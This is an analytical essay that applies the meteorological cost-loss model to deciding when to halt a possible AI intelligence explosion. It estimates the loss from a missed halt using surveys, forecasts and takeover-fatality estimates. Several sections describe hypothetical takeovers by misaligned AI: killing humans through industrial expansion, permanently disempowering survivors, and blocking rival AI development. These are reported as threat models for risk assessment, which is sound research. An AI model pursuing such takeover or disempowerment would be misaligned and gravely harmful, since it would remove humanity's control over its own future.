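# How large is the loss if a runaway intelligence explosion is not halted in time?

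## How the size of the loss enters a decision to halt

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that AI capabilities outpace human oversight. It is a runaway if nobody can stop it once it is well under way. To change the outcome, a halt to the growth of AI capabilities would therefore have to come early, while the evidence is still incomplete. Whoever has the power to order a halt, whether a government or the head of an AI company, could do so when no explosion was coming and lose the benefits of continued progress, or could wait for clearer signs and act too late to stop a real explosion.

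How likely an explosion must be to justify a halt depends on how the loss from a needless halt compares with the loss from a missed detection. The missed-detection loss is the expected harm if an explosion is real and nobody halts it in time. Estimates of this loss range from roughly zero to far more than the value of every life on Earth, partly because people expect different outcomes and partly because they disagree about whose lives to count.

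### The signs in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began publishing figures on how much AI contributes to building its successors. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL. AI worked with humans on more than 90% of the research, and Anthropic said that Claude did none of it fully autonomously. A rise from 1% to 26% in a few months is consistent with both the early part of an intelligence explosion and the steep middle of an ordinary adoption curve.

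METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provided an outside check on 5 November. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" even for those who saw it.

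A doubled pace may understate AI's contribution. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capabilities grow with both training compute and better algorithms, so if algorithms alone account for the extra speed, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that output is proportional to the square root of each, labour must have risen by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra adds that discoveries get harder once the easy ones are gone, and arrives at a figure of about ten. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report, though Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and each step rests on a simplified model.

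On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a revised forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their largest piece of evidence was METR's estimate, for which they report a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

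In February, the same group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put measured progress at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of an explosion. In November, the group estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of that scenario. Less than three months before the revision, even the most aggressive of their model forecasts had given an acceleration this large a probability of under 4%. The facts may have changed that fast, but forecasters who were this surprised in November could be surprised again, in either direction.

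People outside the companies have less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate. It takes data on unreleased models to exclude that explanation. This supports the warning in *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance and just as difficult to rule out.

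### The cost–loss model

Road authorities face a similar choice, with lower stakes, whenever ice may form overnight. Gritting the roads costs money, which is wasted if no ice forms. Meteorologists analyse such choices with the cost–loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. In 1966 Allan Murphy, a pioneer in assessing probability forecasts, used it to connect a forecast's accuracy with its value to the people who act on it.

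The model needs two numbers. C is the cost of protective action, and L is the loss if the bad event strikes someone who has not protected themselves. In its simplest form protection works completely, which gives four possible results:

| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Act | C | C |
| Do not act | L | 0 |

Suppose the event has probability p. Acting costs C whether or not the event happens. Not acting costs L if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is p × L. Acting costs less on average when C is smaller than p × L, so the rule is to act when p exceeds C/L. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of protection that costs a tenth of the loss, in which case the user should act whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

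The rule can favour protection even when the event is unlikely. Richardson collects cost–loss ratios from studies of real decisions: about 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.02 is right to protect the crop even when the chance of bad weather is only 3%. Two people who believe the same forecast can rightly make opposite decisions because they have different amounts to lose.

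The model is harder to apply to AI than to orchards. The loss has to be a number. Palmer and Richardson allow it to include human suffering, as it must when a governor decides whether to evacuate a city before a hurricane, but they note that the suffering then needs a numerical value, at least in principle. A bigger worry is that the model relies on averages. A road authority decides every winter night, so good and bad luck can even out, whereas a decision to halt AI development may come only once. Richardson's answer to this kind of worry is to replace money with utility, a scale of how good each outcome is for the person deciding. The best outcome gets 1, the worst gets 0, and an outcome in between is scored by the chance of the best outcome that would make a gamble between best and worst just as acceptable. The rule still holds, but people who dislike risk will protect themselves at probabilities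 below C/L, so C/L is an upper limit on their threshold.

The rule works best when p comes from reliable forecasts, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Weather services can check their forecasts against what happened and adjust, but there is no record of intelligence explosions to check against. This makes p hard to estimate reliably, but it doesn't affect the threshold, so someone can work out how probable an explosion would have to be to justify a halt without first settling how probable it is.

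### From one loss to three factors

In the weather table, the event always brings the loss, but an intelligence explosion might end well, so the missed-detection loss, L, is the product of two quantities, q × S. The catastrophe chance, q, is the probability that an explosion ends in catastrophe if nobody halts it. The severity, S, is the average harm from such a catastrophe, on a scale where the death of everyone now alive counts as 1. The average covers outcomes ranging from disasters that humanity recovers from to extinction. If an unhalted explosion has a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the catastrophe on average does half as much harm as killing everyone, the loss is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1.

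The simple table also assumes that acting gives complete protection. A halt might not. It could postpone a catastrophe that happens anyway once development resumes, or one country could stop while another carries on. Richardson handles partial protection by letting all four cells of the table differ, and finds that the cost must then be compared with the "protectable" part of the loss only. For a halt, that part is the avertable share, a: the fraction of the catastrophe risk that a timely halt would remove for good. The table becomes:

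| | Explosion is real | Explosion is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | C + (1 − a) × q × S | C |
| Do not halt | q × S | 0 |

With probability p that the explosion is real, halting costs C + p × (1 − a) × q × S on average, and carrying on costs p × q × S. The part of the loss that a halt cannot prevent appears on both sides and cancels. Halting has the better expected outcome when C is smaller than p × a × q × S, which puts the action threshold at

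**p\* = C / (a × q × S)**

A halt is justified only if the probability that an explosion is under way is above p*. If the avertable loss a × q × S is smaller than C, the loss from halting, then p* exceeds 100% and a halt would not be justified even if an explosion were certain to be under way.

The probability p concerns whether the explosion is real, and q concerns how it ends if it is real and goes unhalted. Evidence can change one without changing the other. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, the reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but they still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

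Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to an explosion and a 10% chance to catastrophe if it happens. Their overall chance of catastrophe by this route is 2%, but the q in the formula is the 10%. People often quote an overall figure like the 2% when asked how dangerous AI is. That figure already includes the doubt about whether there will be an explosion, and comparing p with the threshold counts that doubt again. Using 2% as q therefore makes the threshold five times too high.

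### A fixed cost for the halt

To show how the size of the loss affects the decision, we hold the harm from a halt fixed from here on. We assume that each year of halt is as bad as the deaths of 0.5% of the people now alive, so a two-year halt gives C = 0.01 on a scale where everyone's death is 1. This harm need not involve any deaths, since it includes slower growth, later cures and forgone conveniences, all converted into the same unit. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a worldwide toll of about 170,000 deaths a day to stress that the world without superintelligence is deadly too. That is some 62 million deaths a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population, so our assumption treats a year of halt as two thirds as bad as all the deaths in a year.

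If a halt at this cost removes the whole risk (a = 1) and the catastrophe would kill everyone (S = 1), a 10% chance of catastrophe gives a threshold of 0.01 / 0.1, or 10%. If the halt removes only half the risk, the threshold doubles to 20%.

Bostrom argues that a sound choice weighs both benefits and harms, so the delay a halt causes to medical cures has to be counted. It can be added to C, the harm done by halting, or subtracted from the loss, since an unhalted explosion would have brought some good along with the danger. Doing both would count it twice. The right choice depends on what would have produced the cures. If ordinary AI progress would have delivered them, a halt forfeits them whether or not the explosion was real, and they belong in C. If only an explosion could have delivered them, a halt forfeits them only if the explosion is real, and they should be subtracted from the loss.

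Whether the cures are deducted from the loss or added to the cost of halting can change the threshold a good deal. Suppose that the cures are worth the lives of 4% of people now alive, and start from the example with the 10% threshold. Deducting them reduces the loss from 0.10 to 0.06 and raises the threshold to 17%. Adding them to the cost instead raises it from 0.01 to 0.05 and the threshold to 50%. Doing both gives 83%, which is wrong because it counts the cures twice. Since the reference cost of 1% already covers whatever a two-year halt forfeits whether or not the explosion is real, only benefits that would come solely from a real explosion can still be deducted from the loss.

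### Why a tenfold larger loss means a tenfold lower threshold

At the threshold probability, the expected loss that a halt prevents equals the loss that the halt itself causes. The loss from halting is fixed at 0.01, so if the avertable loss grows tenfold, the threshold falls to a tenth. The threshold is 10% for an avertable loss of 0.1, 1% for a loss of 1, and 0.1% for a loss of 10.

The result is the same whichever of the three factors grows, but they differ in how far they can grow. Both q and a are fractions and cannot exceed 1, so someone who starts from a 10% chance of catastrophe can lower the threshold at most tenfold by becoming more pessimistic about how explosions end. Severity has no such limit. It stays near 1 if only people now alive count, but it can rise by many orders of magnitude if the people who would never be born count too, which is how thresholds below one in a million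 arise.

A lower threshold does not always change the decision. Someone who thinks the chance of a real explosion is between 5% and 50% will carry on if the avertable loss is below 0.02, where the threshold is above 50%, and will halt if the loss is above 0.2, where the threshold is below 5%. Between these values, the decision depends on the quality of the evidence. Above 0.2, this person will halt whether the loss is 1 or 2,000, but someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand will carry on if the loss is 1 and halt if it is 2,000.

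## From recoverable catastrophe to extinction: what a missed explosion could do

The severity, S, is an average over very different outcomes. A runaway explosion could end in a cyberattack that costs billions of dollars and is over within weeks, or in human extinction. It could also leave almost everyone alive but under AI systems that nobody can remove from power.

These outcomes differ mainly in two numbers. The first, d, is the share of people now alive who die or suffer something equally bad. The second, f, is the share of the value of humanity's long-term future that the catastrophe destroys. An asteroid impact that killed everyone would have d = 1 and f = 1. A pandemic that killed half of all people and then ended would have d = 0.5, with f close to 0 if the survivors rebuilt. A bloodless AI takeover would have d near 0, but f could be close to 1 if the takeover were permanent.

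Someone who counts only harms and benefits to people now alive (a present-generation valuation) can set S equal to the average of d and ignore f. Someone who also counts the future people who would never exist or would live worse lives (a longtermist valuation) adds f multiplied by the value of the whole future, which may be far greater than that of the present population. The two valuations can rank outcomes in opposite orders. For example, the pandemic is worse than the bloodless takeover if only living people count, but may be much less bad if future people count too.

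### Four kinds of outcome

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia would each destroy it. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines it slightly differently, as the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development.

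Neither definition includes a death toll. A permanent takeover could qualify even if nobody died, and a war that killed 95% of humanity would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. The definitions may differ on whether AI killing every human qualifies, because a superintelligent AI is arguably intelligent life that originated on Earth. If it counts as such, Bostrom's definition would apply only if what the AI went on to build was not desirable.

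With these definitions, the outcomes of a missed explosion fall into four classes:

| Outcome | d | f |
|---|---|---|
| Costly but contained loss of control | Below 0.01 | About 0 |
| Mass death with recovery | 0.01 to more than 0.99 | About 0 if recovery is complete |
| Permanent disempowerment with survivors | 0 to nearly 1 | Close to 1, less any value in an AI-run world |
| Extinction caused by AI | 1 | Close to 1, less any value in an AI-run world |

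The first two classes are recoverable catastrophes and the last two are existential ones. Whether an outcome counts as mass death or disempowerment depends on who holds power afterwards, so the death toll is a poor guide to which one it is.

### Contained losses of control and catastrophe in law

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, grade losses of control by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The mildest grade, "Deviation", covers events that are fairly easy to contain and cost less than about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

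A search of 130 works for examples to place on this scale found 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage, and the estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Four of the 12 ended in extinction. The others included pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure.

The middle grade is very wide. The top of the scale is almost 400,000 times the $1.4 billion at which "Bounded" begins, so the same label can cover a costly cyber incident and a pandemic that kills a large part of humanity. Because the scenarios included little about persistence, Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both scales. As a result, a more harmful scenario automatically counts as harder to stop, and the grades can't represent a plague that kills half the world and ends, or a takeover that kills few people and never ends. Stix and colleagues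 also excluded human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Their grades are useful for separating contained events from the rest, but d and f have to vary independently for the worse outcomes.

Lawmakers use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same thresholds but specifies that the harm must arise from a single incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier version of the bill used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, according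 to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill released in July 2026 by Rep. Trahan's office, also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

Fifty deaths are about six billionths of the world's population. The reference cost of a two-year halt, 0.01, equals roughly 83 million deaths, so even a certain catastrophe at the legal minimum would be more than a million times too small to justify a halt. This is not a criticism of the laws, which require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Those measures cost far less than a halt, and the cost–loss rule supports low-cost precautions against small losses.

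A probability of "catastrophe" taken from one context can mislead when used in the other. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. Their examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths give a d of about 0.0001, and a financial loss may involve no deaths.

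The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports survey forecasts from May and June 2026, including the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 35% among the general public. Using the 62% as the catastrophe chance, q, while assuming that everyone dies would overstate the loss enormously.

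### How many people an AI takeover would kill

Most arguments for a halt concern a takeover by misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if a takeover happens, about 50% of living people would die on average, and the probability of human extinction would be about 25%.

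These figures apply only if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power and no human group controls those AIs. Power that AIs acquire through deals they largely honour does not count as seized. Extinction means the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. Death includes changes to a person's mind that turn them into somebody very different without their informed consent, but not copying a mind into a computer if the person is happy with it.

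Greenblatt accepts that AIs with all the power and no motive at all to keep humans alive would end up killing everyone. The most likely cause would be industrial expansion, which could boil the oceans or consume the planet for materials. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues for the same conclusion about an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity. The disagreement is over whether AIs would be truly indifferent.

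Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A very weak motive would therefore be enough. The AIs might have picked one up in training, or they might spare humans as part of a trade with others who care about human survival, such as aliens they meet later.

Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a weak motive at about 85%. He gives a 20% chance that a weak motive would not be enough, because the AIs are impatient, cannot coordinate with their rivals or never get round to acting on it. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a roughly 70% chance that a weak motive exists and is enough. The odds improve a little because some AIs might care a good deal about humans and others might not want fast growth. That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large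 fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Other deaths would come from the takeover itself. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill because it could not be confident of winning otherwise, and failed takeover attempts could also be deadly. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the struggle for power kills 25% of people on average and has a 5% chance of killing everyone. He adds a small chance that AIs actively want to kill people. Altogether, his estimates give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, which adds 26 percentage points to the expected death toll and brings it to about half of all people.

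Greenblatt describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the total depends heavily on the estimated 85% chance that AIs would care at least a little. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Using 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, lowers the chance that weak motives exist and suffice from about 70% to about 10%. Most people would then die in most takeovers. The disagreement is mainly about the motives of AI systems that nobody has built yet, so there is little evidence to settle it.

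Outcomes in the middle of the range are also open to doubt. In many of Greenblatt's cases, a substantial minority of humanity dies and the rest survive. But people who saw their habitat disappearing would fight back, which would give AIs that had no previous wish to kill them a reason to do so. A takeover might therefore kill either few people or everyone. If so, an expected death toll of half of humanity would require a nearly 50% chance of extinction, twice Greenblatt's figure.

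Survivors of a takeover might be much worse off than they are now. Counting mistreatment as well as deaths, Greenblatt rates a takeover as about as bad for living people as the death of three fifths of them, or d = 0.6. Extinction contributes 0.25 of that 0.6, so the takeovers that leave survivors must have an average d of about 0.47.

With S = 0.6, a 10% chance of takeover and a halt that removes the whole risk, the action threshold is 0.01 / 0.06, or 17%. Greenblatt thinks it should make little difference to what people do whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of humanity. This is reasonable for longtermists, since humanity loses control of its future either way. But if we count only deaths among people alive today, the threshold is 40% if a takeover would kill 25% of them and 11% if it would kill 90%. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that an explosion is under way would carry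 on in the first case and halt in the second.

### What the surveys measure

The best-known figures for the risk of AI catastrophe come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish in AI. In 2023 it asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and its *FAQ* lists the results as forthcoming. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

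The researchers disagreed widely, which the median does not show. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The wording of the question also affected the answers. When AI Impacts asked a separate group about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. Logically, it should have been no higher than the first median, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome in the original question.

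The sample may also be skewed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many questions seemed written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics stayed away for the same reason, the results overstate the field's concern.

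Kauk put the original question to 241 language models and got much closer agreement, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak support for the 10% figure. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which include published polls of experts.

Even a perfectly reliable answer to this question would not determine S on a present-generation valuation, because the question combines extinction and disempowerment. Suppose two people answer 10%. The first has in mind AI killing everyone, so S is 1 and the threshold is 10%. The second has in mind a peaceful and permanent transfer of power that harms living people as much as the death of 5% of them. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005, which is half the loss from halting. The threshold is therefore 200%, so on this valuation the second person should never halt.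 On a longtermist valuation the two could have almost the same threshold, because both think humanity would lose most of its future.

Questions about death tolls separate the outcomes better. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it was that, by 2100, there would be an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Experts had to assume either slow progress, with AI in 2030 still a capable assistant, or rapid progress, with AI in 2030 matching or surpassing the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median estimate was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

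The rapid scenario resembles the aftermath of an intelligence explosion, but the 10% forecast for it is not quite q, because the forecasters could allow for a response such as a halt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A forecast that assumed no halt should be higher. The question also leaves out takeovers that kill less than a tenth of humanity.

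The institute's earlier forecasting tournament, in 2022, included a separate question about extinction, defined as a human population below 5,000. AI experts gave a median probability of 12% to an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of people by 2100 and 3% to extinction by AI. Superforecasters gave 2.1% and 0.38%. Dividing the medians roughly suggests that about a quarter of these catastrophes would end in extinction according to the experts, and a little under a fifth according to the superforecasters. Assuming the rest killed 30% of people on average, the experts' S would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3, or just under 0.5. The two groups differ almost sixfold on how likely a catastrophe is, but much less on how bad it would be.

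The institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants gave a 20% chance to an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, with either a population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. When the institute asked instead about more than 60% of humans dying within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. Both groups evidently thought that most of humanity could die without a permanent collapse.

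That definition misses an outcome many people fear. Under AI rule, the economy could grow explosively and billions of people could live on, so neither limit would be reached even though humanity had permanently lost control. Greenblatt objected that the definition captured only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI.

The main estimates answer different questions:

| Estimate | Event | Condition | Probability |
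|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None, and no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | The same | Slow AI progress | 2% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Population below 5,000 by 2100 | None | 3% |
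| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Population below 5,000 by 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | None | 20% (concerned), 0.12% (sceptics) |
| Redwood Research | Extinction within 300 years | Misaligned AIs have taken over | 25% |

The unconditional estimates are too low to use as q. Whichever estimate is used, S has to describe the same event. Greenblatt gives takeover a 30% chance if AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. Treating takeover as the catastrophe gives a loss of 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, and a threshold of 5.6%. Counting only extinction gives 0.3 × 0.25 × 1, or 0.075, and a threshold of 13%. The second calculation uses the same beliefs but leaves out the losses from takeovers that humanity survives.

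### Whether humanity could recover

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most readers to think the opposite. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of its history may lie ahead.

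Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using 80% deaths for the middle outcome. Most participants did judge the first difference greater. More judged extinction uniquely bad when prompted to consider long-term consequences, and a clear majority did when told that the future would be extremely good. People's first answers therefore seem to reflect what they happen to be thinking about as well as what they value.

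Moving from peace to the 99% war adds 0.99 to d, and moving from there to extinction adds only 0.01. Parfit thinks the second move matters more because it also destroys the future. His view assumes that the survivors of the 99% war have a good chance of recovery. If that chance is 90%, the expected f after the war is 0.1, and the death of the last 1% adds another 0.9. If recovery were impossible, the war would already have destroyed the future, and killing the survivors would add almost nothing to f.

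There are reasons to think recovery would be likely after an ordinary disaster. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez judges extinction within about a generation to be exceedingly unlikely if half the population dies and infrastructure survives. Rodriguez considers it still very unlikely if 90% die amid severe damage to infrastructure and the climate, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% die, which would leave some 800,000 people. Scattered groups of survivors would have stocks of food and tools to use while they relearned how to farm.

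Avoiding extinction is easier than rebuilding an industrial society. Ord points out that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without ending European civilisation, and that farming and cities arose independently in several parts of the world. Survivors of a modern collapse would also have domesticated crops, books and ruins to learn from, but fewer easily accessible fossil fuels than the first industrialists had. Haydn Belfield's *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) raises the possibility that survivors rebuild a civilisation worse than the one they lost. The evidence is limited because past collapses were regional and left other societies intact, so nobody has observed a recovery from a global one.

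A bigger difficulty is that these arguments assume the disaster ends. Once a virus runs out of hosts or a war runs out of weapons, nothing is deliberately working against the survivors. AIs that had taken power would still be there and could respond to whatever the survivors tried. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make the same distinction in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think humanity could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes from AI used as a tool, such as wars or engineered pathogens, but not recover from AI systems capable of permanently disempowering it.

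Such AIs would have a reason to block a recovery even if they did not mind humans being alive. Scher and colleagues suggest that the AIs might kill people to stop them from building powerful competing AIs. Restricting what people could build would serve the same purpose with fewer deaths. The human population and its income could then return to their old levels or exceed them, while the AIs kept making every important decision. Counting survivors is therefore a reliable way to estimate f after a plague but not after a takeover.

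If the AIs lost, the ordinary evidence on recovery would apply again. Rogue AIs might release a pathogen and kill a billion people before being shut down, which would give a d of about 0.12 and an f close to 0. The survivors would still know how to build AI, or would relearn it as they rebuilt, and could run into another explosion. Their f would be how much the first disaster raised the chance that they failed to recover or that a later attempt went wrong. The disaster could also lower the risk of a later attempt going wrong, since people who had lived through one failed takeover might be more careful.

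### The value of a world run by AI

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build a future, whereas misaligned AIs that took over would still exist and might build a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. If that civilisation had a share v of the value of a future under human control, the fraction of value lost in the takeover would be only f = 1 − v.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, takes the possibility seriously in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He separates two questions that people tend to confuse, whether an AI deserves moral consideration and whether it would be a "good successor", one to which humans could be happy to hand over the world. The value of v depends on the second question, because an AI might have experiences and deserve moral consideration yet still want things that would make for a worthless future. Christiano thinks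 that some unaligned AIs might be good successors, and that it is worth finding out which.

Christiano rejects the view that AIs would be good successors by default. Its supporters tend to see AIs as humanity's children, who will have their own strange forms of art. He replies that it is just as apt to compare AIs to corporations, and that an automated company spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit would be nothing to celebrate.

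Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives a reason to expect v to be close to zero. Human values have many parts, and losing even one could ruin the result. An AI that shared all of them except the dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Nate Soares, in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), is similarly pessimistic about misaligned AI, although he expects much more from aliens. Aliens would have evolved, probably in groups, and might care about some of the same things as humans, whereas AI systems acquire their goals very differently.

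The argument from fragility is strongest if good futures have to match human values closely. Someone who thinks that happiness or rich experience is valuable whoever has it will see more ways for an AI civilisation to have value, though it would still have to contain a lot of such experience. No experiment could settle this, because it depends partly on moral philosophy and partly on what the AIs would want, which may differ between training runs. v could also be negative. Greenblatt thinks that goals left over from training could lead to somewhat bad universes, and if the AI's future were worse than an empty one, f would exceed 1.

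None of this affects the threshold on a present-generation valuation, since v concerns only the future. It affects a longtermist valuation less than the strength of the disagreement might suggest. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the AIs would be good successors, achieving 80% of the value of a human future, and expects nothing of value otherwise. The average v is then 0.16 and f is 0.84, which raises the threshold by about a fifth. The average v would have to be 0.9 to raise it tenfold.

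## Valuing the loss by the lives of people now alive

Someone who counts only people now alive can leave out the value of the far future, but still has to compare the deaths in a catastrophe with the losses from a halt, much of which would be lost income rather than lost lives. Governments make this kind of comparison when they decide whether a crash barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life (VSL), an exchange rate between money and small risks of death.

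### How small risks give a value for a life

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) illustrates the method in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The VSL is therefore $10 million, although nobody in the group put a price on their own life or anyone else's.

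Economists usually infer such payments from behaviour. Dangerous jobs pay more than otherwise similar safe ones, and people spend money on smoke detectors and safer cars. Other researchers ask people what they would pay.

The Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021, updated every year). In its guidelines for economic analyses, the EPA (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, the average of 26 estimates that range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million, all from studies published between 1974 and 1991. The official figures look more precise than the evidence behind them, so a round $10 million will do for most purposes.

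### The price of 330 million lives

Valued at $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion. That is more than 100 years of US gross domestic product (GDP), which is about $31 trillion a year going by the figures in a Stanford article by Gilson (2026). At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, the total would be about 150 years of GDP.

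Almost any purely economic cost looks small compared with the value of all American lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that during the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity, in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If a halt to AI development also cost 4% of one year's GDP and nothing else, it would cost $1.24 trillion, or 0.00038 of the value of all American lives. If an unhalted explosion has a 10% chance of killing everyone and the halt removes the whole risk, the action threshold is 0.00038 / 0.1, or 0.38%. With the reference cost of 0.01 instead, the threshold is 10%.

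The lowest of the EPA's 26 VSL estimates would raise the 0.38% threshold to 2.8%, and the highest would lower it to about 0.12%. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that an explosion was under way would therefore halt whichever estimate they used.

More importantly, the 4% price leaves out the lives that would be lost to a delay. At $10 million per life, $1.24 trillion equals 124,000 lives. At the worldwide death rate of 0.75% a year, about five million of 330 million people die in two years. If the progress lost in a two-year halt would have prevented one in 40 of those deaths, the lost lives would be worth as much as the lost output. The reference cost allows for far more deaths than this. For the United States alone, it is equivalent to 3.3 million deaths, or $33 trillion, slightly more than a year's GDP.

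### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones assumes that AI development will continue, and asks how much of its income a society should spend on making it safer. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. The only danger comes at the end of a period of several years, when everyone may die. Spending more on safety lowers this risk but leaves less to consume in the meantime.

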